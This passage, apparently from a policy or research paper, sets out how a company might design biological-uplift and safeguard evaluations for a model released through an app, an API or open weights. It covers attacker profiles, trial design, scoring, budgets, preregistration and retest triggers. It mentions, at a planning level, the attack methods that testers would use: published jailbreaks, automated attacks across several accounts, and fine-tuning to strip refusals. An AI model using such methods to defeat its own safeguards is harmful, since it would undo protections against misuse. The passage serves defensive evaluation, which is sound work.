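The company should start by naming the population for each access mode. It should add to Zhang's six attributes the attackers' level of access and any work by other people that they can use, such as published jailbreaks, ready-made agents or copies of the model with the safeguards removed. NIST notes that one capability may call for several attacker profiles. Here the company might choose one profile for novices and another for trained biologists who have used only chatbots. A rough calculation like the one above can help it choose, and it should include any group that would account for most of the result if an uncertain number were ten times higher.

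The company then matches the test to these people. The table gives one possible design.

| | Consumer app | API | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Prompts and the app's own tools | Scripts, agents and outside tools, plus fine-tuning if the company sells it | Fine-tuning to remove refusals and add ability, plus agents and tools |
| Participants in an uplift trial | Novices and trained biologists, some with a working jailbreak | The same groups, with a ready-made agent | The same groups, with the altered model already running |
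| Safeguard test | Skilled testers who try to get past filters and bans | The same, with automated attacks and several accounts | Cost and time to strip the model, and how well it works afterwards |
| Time and budget | What one persistent person could spend | What a small group or a reseller could spend | What a team that publishes its work could spend on altering the model |
| Not covered | People who obtain the weights | People who obtain the weights | People with methods that don't exist yet |

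For open weights, the company's own engineers can stand in for the team that fine-tunes the model, and the novices and biologists can then use the fine-tuned version.

Testers should also score answers to fit the attacker's knowledge. In the most realistic option that Clymer and colleagues describe for novices, testers don't know the correct answers and are penalized heavily for submitting a wrong one, because a real novice would lose time by acting on it. In the most cautious option, testers know the answers in advance and can see when the model is wrong. That is closer to an expert's position, so a company that tests for both groups could use both methods.

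The company should state its testing budget in money and tokens, and run the hardest tasks at more than one level of spending. If the success rate is still rising at the highest level, attackers who can pay more will probably do better than the testers. OpenAI treats the result of any one-time test as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because elicitation methods keep improving.

The company should register the design with an outside body before anyone sees the results. The record should include the population, the tasks, the elicitation, the number of attempts, the budget, the control group and the result that would change the release decision. Zhang takes the American Economic Association's registry of economic trials as a model. Dangerous details can stay confidential as long as the outside body can check them against the final report. NIST also suggests a margin of safety, which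 should be larger for more severe or less certain risks. The company should register that margin too, since it might be tempted to shrink it after a bad result.

The published result should state whom it doesn't cover. For the app, it might read: "This result applies to people with at most an undergraduate biology degree who use the app for up to eight weeks. It does not apply to trained virologists, to API customers or to anyone who has the weights." Readers could then see that the result doesn't support publishing the model.

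Finally, the company should decide in advance what will trigger a new test. If it adds tools or starts selling fine-tuning, users can do more with the model, so it should repeat the capability test. If a jailbreak becomes public or the company lifts filters for vetted customers, it should repeat the safeguard test for the people affected. In its document for regulators, OpenAI similarly records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for a release may stop holding.

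Zhang's proposed audits would take place when a company changes its safety policy or releases a frontier model. Publishing the weights of a model that is already on sale should count as a new release, even though the model hasn't changed. In this example, the company would have to finish the fine-tuning test and the trials with the altered model before the six months were up.
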